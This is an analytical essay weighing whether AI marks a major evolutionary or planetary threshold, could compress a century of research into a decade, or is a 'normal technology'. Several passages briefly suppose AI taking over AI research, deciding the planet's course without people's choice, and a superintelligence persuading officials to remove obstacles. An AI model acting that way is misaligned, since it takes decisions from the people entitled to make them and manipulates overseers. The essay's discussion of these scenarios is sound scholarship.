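Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes the broader claim in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* that AI has all the marks of a major transition, including a division of labour between the partners. Until the 2020s, all complex modelling of the world took place in brains. He expects machines that can do it to outnumber people soon and to run far faster than nerves. He thinks transitions seem to come at ever shorter intervals because each one produces a better learner, which reaches the next one sooner. He sees no point in waiting for AGI because he thinks general AI already exists and the rest is a matter of degree.

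His evidence is mostly about dependence. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food. New Yorkers couldn't do this, because farming, cities and then engines have made them as reliant on one another and on machines as cells are on a body. He imagines a nuclear explosion high above the United States that destroys electronics across the country. People would have coped in 1924, when half of American homes had no electricity, but today there would be mass death.

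The example is convincing about dependence, but it doesn't answer Nejad Kourki's objection, since a country that can't survive without electricity still doesn't reproduce. Agüera y Arcas also counts farming, cities and steam power as major transitions. With a list that broad, AI could be included and still be no more than another industrial revolution.

### The thresholds of big history

The historian David Christian organizes 13.8 billion years of the universe's history around what he calls thresholds of increasing complexity. In *An Introduction to Big History*, Bain defines a threshold as a moment when particular ingredients come together under the right "Goldilocks Conditions" and form something new and more complex. Christian's eight thresholds are the Big Bang, stars, heavier chemical elements, the solar system, life, humans, farming, and the modern world with its fossil fuels.

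Farming is the seventh threshold in Christian's scheme. The Big History Project, a school course built on that scheme, lists the conditions that had to be in place. People had built up knowledge of plants, animals and soils over many generations. They had settled every part of the world, and some had begun to live close together, so the same land had to feed more people. Then, a little over 10,000 years ago, the last ice age gave way to a warmer and more stable climate. Under those conditions, communities in several regions adopted techniques that drew more energy and food from the land. People had met some of these conditions for a long time, but none was sufficient by itself.

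AI is easy to describe in the same way because the definition excludes so little. The ingredients would be digitised text, fast chips and methods for training neural networks, and the Goldilocks conditions would include cheap electricity and investors willing to spend huge sums. The result is new and complex.

In *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History* (2022), Fred Spier, one of the founders of big history, argues that the field should give up thresholds because he finds no stated criteria for deciding which rises in complexity qualify. He asks why photosynthesis, the control of fire, the first states and today's computer networks are missing. He writes that when he raised this in private, people usually answered that the choice was arbitrary but worked well in teaching. Three of the eight thresholds concern humans, whose history, which Spier starts seven million years ago, covers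 0.175 percent of the time that life has existed. Because people drew up the list for other people, it will probably have room for AI, but we would learn little about the planet from AI's inclusion.

Aeon's *We should be wary about what Big History overlooks in its myth* also criticizes Big History because humans in its story seem to be largely passive vehicles for flows of energy. Calling AI the next threshold, like calling it an earthquake, risks leaving people's choices out of the account.

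Christian's candidate for the ninth threshold is a "conscious planet". In *The Ninth Threshold*, he predicts that the deliberate decisions of billions of people will shape how the Earth develops. The ingredient is a species powerful enough to change its planet, and the Goldilocks condition is that its members can cooperate across the whole of it. He leaves AI out entirely, and his optimism depends on people making the decisions. AI might help people cooperate on that scale, or it might make the decisions itself and consciously direct the planet in a way that people had not chosen.

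### What changes a planet?

A scheme based on energy gives researchers more to measure. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (Frank, Alberti and Kleidon, 2017) sorts planets by their free energy, the energy available to do work, and by the processes that generate it.

| Class | What generates free energy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Almost nothing, because there is no atmosphere | Mercury, the Moon |
| II | Winds and other movements of an atmosphere | Venus, Mars |
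| III | The same, plus life too sparse to change the planet | Earth before the Great Oxidation |
| IV | Life abundant enough to change the whole planet | Earth after the Great Oxidation |
| V | Technology as well, in a form the planet can sustain | None known |

The Great Oxidation, about 2.4 billion years ago, took Earth from Class III to Class IV. Some bacteria had evolved a kind of photosynthesis that splits water and gives off oxygen as waste. Iron in the oceans and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen until the bacteria produced more than these could take up, and then it accumulated in the air. Before that, according to an estimate that Frank and colleagues use, photosynthesis produced about 5 percent as much living matter as it does now. Afterwards, living things controlled the atmosphere's composition and altered how rocks weathered and how much of the sun's energy went into chemical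 work.

Frank and colleagues describe today's Earth as a hybrid between Class IV and Class V. People have taken over more than half of the land surface, and they move about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, against a natural flow of 1.1 million. But nobody knows whether a civilisation that uses this much energy can last for centuries. To reach Class V, people would have to generate far more energy while doing far less damage. As an illustration, Frank and colleagues calculate what would happen if solar panels with an efficiency of 20 percent covered the Sahara:

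9 × 10¹² m² × 200 W/m² × 0.20 = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ W

That is 360 terawatts, or about 16 times the 22 terawatts that civilisation uses. They also consider turning the desert green with desalinated seawater. The new plants would store about 27 terawatts, and desalination would use between 1.3 and 5 terawatts.

By this standard AI is still very small. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's total. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The 2024 figure averages 0.047 terawatts, or 0.2 percent of the 22 terawatts. The share would still be under 1 percent if it included the fuel lost in power stations, and AI accounts for only part of what data centres do.

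AI's small energy footprint is a weaker objection than it seems. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all eight billion use about 0.16 terawatts. That is also less than 1 percent of civilisation's total, yet those brains direct how the rest is used. AI's effect on the planet will likewise depend much more on what people and machines do on its advice than on the power it draws. The bacteria that filled the air with oxygen must also have had a small footprint at first, when they were rare.

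In *Planetary Sapience*, Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, imagines a sped-up film of Earth's 4.5 billion years. In the last moments, satellites appear in a cloud around the planet, and cables wrap the land and the seabed. Bratton regards this network as something the Earth has evolved, like its plants and animals, and argues that people could not have understood climate change without it. He writes that intelligence is beginning to move into silicon. If minds no longer need living cells, they might spread farther and last longer than any organism could, which would be new in the planet's history.

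Bratton also stresses that this network is physical. It reaches down to mines in central Africa, and people dig the mines, build the chip factories and maintain the power lines. AI needs most of the world's industry, whereas the oxygen-producing bacteria needed only sunlight, water and a few minerals. AI could still be a threshold despite this dependence, since animals depend on plants for food and oxygen and have still changed the Earth. But unlike plants, the people who supply AI can decide to stop, at least for now. Newman's robots on Ceres would mine and build for themselves, so they wouldn't rely on people for supplies.

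The planetary classes don't distinguish between a planet run by people and one run by AI. If people ran one planet on solar power and AI systems ran another the same way, the two could have identical energy budgets. Frank and colleagues consider it possible that technology will become so autonomous that scientists should treat it as a system separate from life, but they have no class for that.

### Epoch or event?

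Geologists define the Holocene by climate, though Silver, like many people, thinks of it as the period in which humans became dominant. About 11,700 years ago a cold spell ended abruptly, leaving a chemical trace in Greenland's ice. In 2008 geologists made a particular depth in one Greenland ice core the official start of the Holocene. When the climate warmed, farming was only beginning, in a few places. The warmer climate helped make human dominance possible, but the boundary would be in the same place if people had remained hunters. The Holocene is therefore a poor precedent for starting an epoch with an invention.

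An epoch is a stretch of time that must begin at the same moment everywhere, so geologists need a signal they can find in rock, mud or ice around the world to establish one. An event can begin at different times in different places and last for millions of years, and it needs no formal vote. The Great Oxidation is an event, yet it changed the planet more than the start of the Holocene did, so a place on the official timescale does not measure importance.

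This distinction was decisive in the debate over the Anthropocene, the proposed epoch of human dominance. A working group wanted it to start in 1952, when plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests began to settle in the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada. In March 2024 the responsible committee of geologists rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result. Critics thought it absurd to start the epoch in 1952, when people had been clearing forests and ploughing land for thousands of years and burning coal on a large scale for two centuries. The geologist Philip Gibbard and others had already suggested calling the Anthropocene an event, one that started at different times on different continents and is still going on.

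AI could not become an epoch under these rules. Its chips and cables would end up in the same layer as the plastic and concrete of the last hundred years, with nothing to mark a separate beginning. The dates are also so close together that a geologist in the distant future might find it very hard to tell whether the steam engine or the language model came first. Geologists give the start of the Holocene an uncertainty of 99 years, which is longer than electronic computers have existed. Spier calculates that the time since the industrial revolution is 0.0000067 percent of the history of life.

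AI would fit more naturally into the Anthropocene event, as a late phase of a change that people began long ago. Some of those who make the largest claims for AI describe it similarly. In Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, Wright calls AI "the crystallization of the noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth. The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin developed the idea of the noosphere in the 1920s. In Wright's account, it began to form when the ancestors of modern humans shared thoughts and made tools. In 1945, eleven years before the conference that people usually take as the start of AI research, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that humanity was already living through a planetary change.

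On this reading, AI is a late phase of an event already under way, but a late phase can have larger effects than everything before it. Complex cells had existed for more than a billion years when animals spread across the oceans. The reading therefore supports the normal-technology view less than it might seem to. It does give a reason to expect that people will keep making the decisions, since they have directed every phase of the event so far.

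Scholars named all the thresholds on these lists after they knew what had followed. An observer who saw a few joined cells 1.63 billion years ago could not have known that some multicellular lineage would one day cover the continents, and predicting this for any given lineage would usually have been wrong. Rainey adds that a transition involving AI would be unusually hard to spot, because AI arrives as a product and people go on seeing it as a tool. Without hindsight, it is premature in 2026 to be certain that AI is a threshold, but the fact that the world still looks ordinary is only weak evidence that it isn't one.

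## Could AI speed up the invention of everything else?

Every general-purpose technology has helped people invent other things. Electricity ran the instruments in laboratories and computers did the calculations, but people chose the problems and came up with the ideas. The main argument that AI differs in kind is that it could do this work too, including inventing better AI. The pace of invention would then no longer depend on how many researchers a society can educate and pay.

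Newman's Second Thoughts essay argues that past inventions had limited effects because people could adapt each one to only some uses, whereas AI may eventually adapt itself to any task. He says that it can't do so yet, and a reader who commented on the essay doubted that it was even improving in that way. The reader's father had tried to transcribe a lot of handwritten documents with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but he got random letters and could do little except wait. Google's later model, Gemini 3, did the job well enough to be useful. The improvement came from developers building a better model, not from AI adapting itself to the task. If that is how AI improves, it will become more adaptable than people only when new models arrive faster than people can retrain, and how fast they arrive depends on who or what builds them.

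Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, predicts that AI systems will design their own successors by December 2028. He compares such a system to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself "without any outside technology needed". He writes that no technology has ever done this, but he thinks AI could within two years. His evidence comes partly from Anthropic. When he returned from leave in February 2026, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing and checking the work of Claude Opus 4.6 instead. In one experiment, a single person set the initial directions for nine AI agents, which then did the research. People still chose what to study and checked the results, so this is far from AI improving itself without outside help. But it is a reason to take seriously his conclusion that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology".

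### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had come in ten years. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. People would not speed up along with the technology, so a better comparison may be a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely once AI matches human researchers, and most of their paper is about the challenges this would bring.

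Their argument begins with growth rates. In March 2025 they estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were also cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together these amount to a gain of more than tenfold a year, which developers can use to make models cheaper to run. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives

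10 × 2.5 = 25

so developers could run 25 times as many copies of a model each year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 percent, which is 600 times as fast.

These rates may not last. The web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that simply making the first stage of training larger seems to be yielding less than it used to.

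While AI does only a tiny share of research, even this growth has little visible effect. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people do, and that amount grew 25-fold a year, it would catch up in just over two years. The ordinary growth figures of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against the argument. But copies add up in this way only if each one can do the whole job, because adding more copies doesn't supply a skill that all of them lack.

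MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore single out what they call parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all of the roughly ten million human researchers. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades. It hasn't yet, since no model has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. They then sketch two versions of the decade after parity.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
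|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort after ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

Only the aggressive version includes an intelligence explosion, a loop of software improvements that could continue without more chips. Such a loop can easily fade. The Xerox 914 photocopier, which went on sale in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, including the engineers who designed the next photocopier. So copiers helped to improve copiers, but only very slightly and not for long. For AI's loop to keep going, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. If the first AI researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors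 achieve only a 1.5-fold gain, the explosion dies out. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate about a 50% chance of a loop that speeds up progress. If it happened, the software could improve a lot, because by a rough estimate language models use 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood.

In the conservative version, there is no such loop, and power shortages prevent developers from training larger models. Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would still deliver a century of progress in a decade. So someone who rejects the intelligence explosion still has to answer the argument for a compressed century.

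### Diminishing returns

Ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as many discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a formula from the theory of economic growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. It is set at 0.75, so 100 times the effort yields only about 30 times the progress. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for people making the easier discoveries first. This effect is strong enough that the pace of progress stayed roughly the same between 1930 and 2020, even though the world's research effort rose about 20-fold.

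If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, the formula settles at a growth rate for technology of

0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25%

To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first increase about 21.5-fold, because the pace of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.75, and 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort must then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up as discoveries get harder, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is a little over 600-fold. In the conservative scenario, effort increases 10 million-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

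They then allow for laboratories, equipment and experiments, which thinking alone can't supply. Labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research in the United States, so they give thinking 70 percent of the weight in the formula and hold everything physical constant. After rounding up, they arrive at a requirement of 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. (Their closing summary describes that scenario as a ten billion-fold increase, but growth of 5-fold a year for ten years comes to about ten million.)

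### How far can thinking replace experiments?

A thousandfold margin protects the argument against errors in the growth rates. If AI research effort grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, it would still rise nearly 10,000-fold in a decade. But the margin does not protect the argument if the formula itself is wrong. Researchers estimated the formula's exponents from a period in which effort rose about 20-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to a rise of 10 million-fold. Taken literally, the formula implies that, with λ at 0.75, such a rise would make research almost 180,000 times as fast before the growing difficulty of discoveries slowed it down.

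In a footnote, they try a different formula, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. It describes a world where extra researchers soon run out of useful work until the next experiment finishes. The same 10-million-fold increase then makes research only 13 times as fast, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". Their case is slightly weaker than that figure suggests, because research would reach that speed only at the end of the decade. The decade would then contain about 70 years of progress at today's pace, or roughly 40 if discoveries also become harder at the rate they assume.

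Forty years of progress in ten would still be extraordinary. But the difference between 40 years and 300 comes from a single assumption, that more thinking can keep making up for a shortage of experiments. This assumption affects the estimate more than any of the growth rates do, and nobody has evidence about it at anything near the scale the argument requires.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think AI could still compress a century of progress into a decade. The weakest is that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could provide a century's worth even if medicine stood still. But the century they want to compress included penicillin and the contraceptive pill, and a hundred years of mathematics without new medicine would change most people's lives far less. They also point out that AI could learn more from existing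 data or replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures that would have taken an enormous amount of work to determine experimentally. Their best argument is that if experiments are scarce, researchers with almost unlimited time to think can choose them much better. A 2026 study allows a partial check on this.

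### AI as a researcher in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, come from a field where the argument should work best. In computing, Clark's list of milestones includes Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found unknown flaws in software. A computer can check a proof, and a researcher can quickly test whether a suspected flaw is real, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. These results are strong evidence that AI can replace a great deal of human thinking in fields where thinking is most of the work, but we can't infer much from them about other fields.

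AI research lies somewhere in between. It happens entirely on computers, but its experiments use expensive chips and can take days or weeks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose these experiments. Its eight open-ended tasks included selecting training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment, without writing any of the code, to a second AI system that carried it out and reported the result. This second system was the same in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. A model that reached the expert's final score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 counted as twice as efficient.

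The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human's. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's best reply, because a lab whose AI chooses experiments twice as well needs half the time on the same chips.

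Other results from the study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of the time they took, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The time models need to reach a good answer is therefore improving much faster than the quality of their answers. The models were also worse than the experts at judging the significance of results. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

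Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to label 540 submissions by models for originality, and found none with a component that was new to the scientific literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the tasks may leave too little time for invention, or may not need it.

One experiment in the study comes close to testing the central assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and its total cost rose by 53 percent. The confidence interval for the efficiency factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have produced a useful gain or none.

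The tasks are also easier than real AI research in that each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although a drop of that size on so few tasks could be chance. When they fed the three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, since the trend rests on less than a year of data.

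The ability to pick problems worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test, is harder to score because people disagree about which problems those are. Researchers at Anthropic have built a test that comes closer to measuring it, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It scores models by how often they prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers do. Other human researchers would agree with those preferences only an estimated 77 percent of the time.

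### Has AI research sped up?

Even an AI that is very good at research might not speed up a whole laboratory. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, though it usually suggests AI that improves itself alone.

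Both statements can be true. Discoveries become harder as a field advances, which is why the world needed 20 times the research effort to keep the pace of progress steady for 90 years. AI could now be contributing a lot at Google without speeding up progress, by providing much of the extra effort needed each year to keep the same pace. Kavukcuoglu also gave no measurement to support his remark, so the October report is better evidence about the pace of the whole process.

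A faster step may also leave the total time almost unchanged. If writing code takes a tenth of a project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes nine-tenths as long. The remaining steps become the bottleneck, the slow or scarce part that limits the whole process. Clark describes a bottleneck inside Anthropic, where Claude writes so much that people spend more of their time checking its work. He writes that the humans often slow the systems down.

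### Limits outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that the limits on progress lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. To use Clark's comparison, a printer that prints its own finer print heads still needs plastic, electricity and people who want what it prints. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however capable the AI that designed the drug. Developers of an AI system for a hospital have to fit it to the hospital's records, staff and habits, which they can learn about only by trying the system there. Organisations then take more time to adopt what researchers have invented.

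This reply is strongest where the limit is time, consent or law. Better AI design doesn't make patients age faster or give anyone the right to experiment on them. The reply is weaker where the limit is cost. Chips are as external to an AI system as patients are, yet on TasteVal the best model needed less than half as much chip time as the experts for the same result. Better design made that limit matter less, though it didn't remove it. Some outside limits are also choices. For example, progress might well speed up if Anthropic's staff stopped checking Claude's work, though there are good reasons for them to continue.

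MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there could be fixed lags of a few years between a surge in AI research and the resulting technology, but they think these lags would delay the compressed century without preventing it. That is true for a single lag, but if each discovery depends on the outcome of the last, the lags add up. For example, ten five-year trials would take fifty years if each tested an idea from the one before.

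Future evidence could count against either side. MacAskill and Moorhouse's view would be weakened if AI did most of the work at the leading labs for several years and progress still needed as much computing power and time as before. They could explain one such year by saying that AI had not reached parity, but that explanation would become less convincing with each further year. Clark's predictions can be tested sooner. He predicts that by April 2027 people and an AI system will together have made a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, and he expects AI to design its successors without help by December 2028.

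Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be useful to scientists, so a Nobel-winning discovery made with AI wouldn't refute them. Faster AI progress at a lab that had added neither chips nor staff would be much harder for them to explain, because it would mean that a better design had overcome limits they believe lie outside the design. A lasting change in the sciences that depend on slow experiments would also be much harder for them to explain. For example, twice as many new drugs as today might pass their trials each year for several years.

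## What is the case for treating AI as a normal technology?

The claim that the limits on AI lie outside the AI system is part of a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" in three ways. As a description, it means today's AI is a tool. As a prediction about the foreseeable future, it means AI's large effects will take decades to arrive. As a prescription, it means people should keep AI under their control, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

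The view's description of AI today, its prediction about the future and its prescription each need their own evidence. AI could be a tool today and still change society faster than predicted, and evidence about the speed of change can't show that people should stay in charge. Including a prescription also makes the view harder to refute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that human choices could still produce radically different futures, even the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. If people brought that future about by giving up control, the advice to keep control might still have been good even though the prediction had failed.

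### Four stages between a model and its effects

The prediction depends on how much has to happen between the invention of a better AI model and a change in society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan divided this process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
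| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | Reliability lags behind ability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

At the invention stage, fashion can slow a field's progress. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. For most of the last ten years they have relied on one design, the transformer, despite its known limitations. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields that publish more papers. This is the weakest of the four limits, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects would still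 be slow even if progress in methods sped up without limit.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as its main example of slow product development. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collect data for the next version. But this took more than two decades, because a car that learns by making mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Many other products have a milder version of this problem, such as an AI agent that costs its user money by booking the wrong flight. Organisations also leave so much of their knowledge unwritten that developers may have to repeat the learning process in each one.

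Hospitals show why early adoption can be slow too. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in the company's own tests. But it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They found that most used decades-old statistical methods and none used transformers.

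The last stage often requires many people to change together. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. The stages also affect one another. AI companies have already trained their models on most of what the internet offers, so Narayanan thinks AI now has to learn by doing. If he is right, slow adoption also slows the development of better products.

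### How factories took up electricity

Their historical model is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied to understand why computers had done so little for productivity. When Edison opened his generating station in New York in 1882, a typical factory had one steam engine. It turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners put the machines wherever the belts could reach them, often on several floors.

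In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove US factory machinery. Many owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This brought little benefit because the work stayed the same.

Over the next two decades, more owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done and put up single-storey buildings designed around this production line. They also had to hire and train people differently, since workers now had more autonomy. Owners could learn all this only by experimenting in one industry after another. By about 1920 motors provided roughly half of the power, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's station opened.

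Factories were slow to adopt electricity for two reasons, and only one of them clearly applies to AI. The first is that redesigning work takes time with any technology. The second is that owners had good reason to keep a steam-powered factory that still ran well until it wore out, whereas most firms already own the computers they need to use AI. If the second reason caused most of the delay, AI should spread considerably faster than electricity did.

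Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the release of a new model should change anyone's mind about whether AI is a normal technology. They reason that a better model does little by itself, just as a better dynamo in 1890 would have done little for a factory whose machines ran on belts. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people.

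This is consistent, but it means that the steady supply of new models, the most plentiful evidence about AI, can hardly ever count against their thesis. They allow one exception in a footnote to the guide, where they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### Choices and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own nature decides its effects on society. They think these effects come from how people and technology interact, which makes them harder to predict than the technology itself. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded. Similarly,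 many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened, and few foresaw how many people would take chatbots as companions.

If society's response matters this much, people have many chances to influence the outcome. For example, the self-driving company Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It then lost its licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind.

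The usual reply is that competition takes such choices away. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have often raced to cut corners on safety, as with steamboats, mines and meatpacking, and that the races ended once regulation made the companies pay for the harm. This is a good answer for companies under one government, but it is less useful for rival armies, which have no regulator above them. The essay does not cover military AI.

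Narayanan and Kapoor's other main idea is that human ability includes human tools. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and technology. The two conclude that AI's intelligence matters less than its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They also think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI. In chess this makes no difference, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they expect few important tasks to be like chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. Even in a nuclear reactor, where some responses must be faster than a person can manage, people leave those to a narrow automated system and stay in charge of the rest.

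This usefully corrects the habit of comparing a machine with a person who has no tools, but it does not guarantee people a role. If AI improves until a person contributes almost nothing to a task, the two together will still do at least as well as the AI alone, but only because the AI does nearly all the work. The argument therefore depends on how many tasks turn out to be like chess, where a person can add almost nothing to what the AI does alone.

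### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay from May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reach a conclusion similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but they argue about what kind of thing AI is, rather than mostly about speed. They see a language model less as an intelligent agent than as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed this view, which groups language models with markets and bureaucracies.

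These technologies all work by simplifying. Farrell and Shalizi use the term "coarse-graining" for a simple picture that keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards the rest. The price of wheat is one, because a buyer can act on it without knowing anything about the harvest. A census category is another, and a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous amount of text.

Every coarse-graining loses information, and the loss usually helps some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners then bought good and poor grain and mixed them so the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar conflicts, which may be even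 harder to describe because nobody knows exactly what a language model discards.

They are particularly sceptical that AI could replace government officials. Officials often have to choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. An AI system can find the best way to reach a goal, but it can't calculate how much each goal should count, because that is a political question.

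The point holds however capable AI becomes, but it shows only that someone or something has to make these choices, not that people will. A government could hand them to an AI system, which would then direct events as the threshold view describes.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that AI will handle unusual cases badly, because developers train it to perform well on average. The mathematics of 2026 counts against a broad version of this claim, since nobody had ever written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their claim is more convincing for an unusual housing benefit application, where no computer can check whether the decision is right.

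They think AI may prove comparable in importance to markets, bureaucracy and democracy, and they write that the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. But they reject the idea that AI will do away with politics. Shortly after Donald Trump's election to a second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

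### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argues that they focus on the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest ones will determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a patient without anyone's permission. Alexander reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do. He thinks AI spreads this easily because it is so similar to a human assistant that a lawyer who knows how to consult a paralegal already knows roughly how to consult a chatbot.

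This objection is strong on early adoption but weaker on adaptation. A doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan without reorganising the hospital, just as a factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor without reorganising the factory.

Alexander also thinks most of the economy can adopt AI slowly without changing the outcome. In his scenario, the users who matter most are the AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and start using their own new models at once. If those models make AI research much faster, the companies could have superintelligence before hospitals have finished adopting today's models. The superintelligence could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

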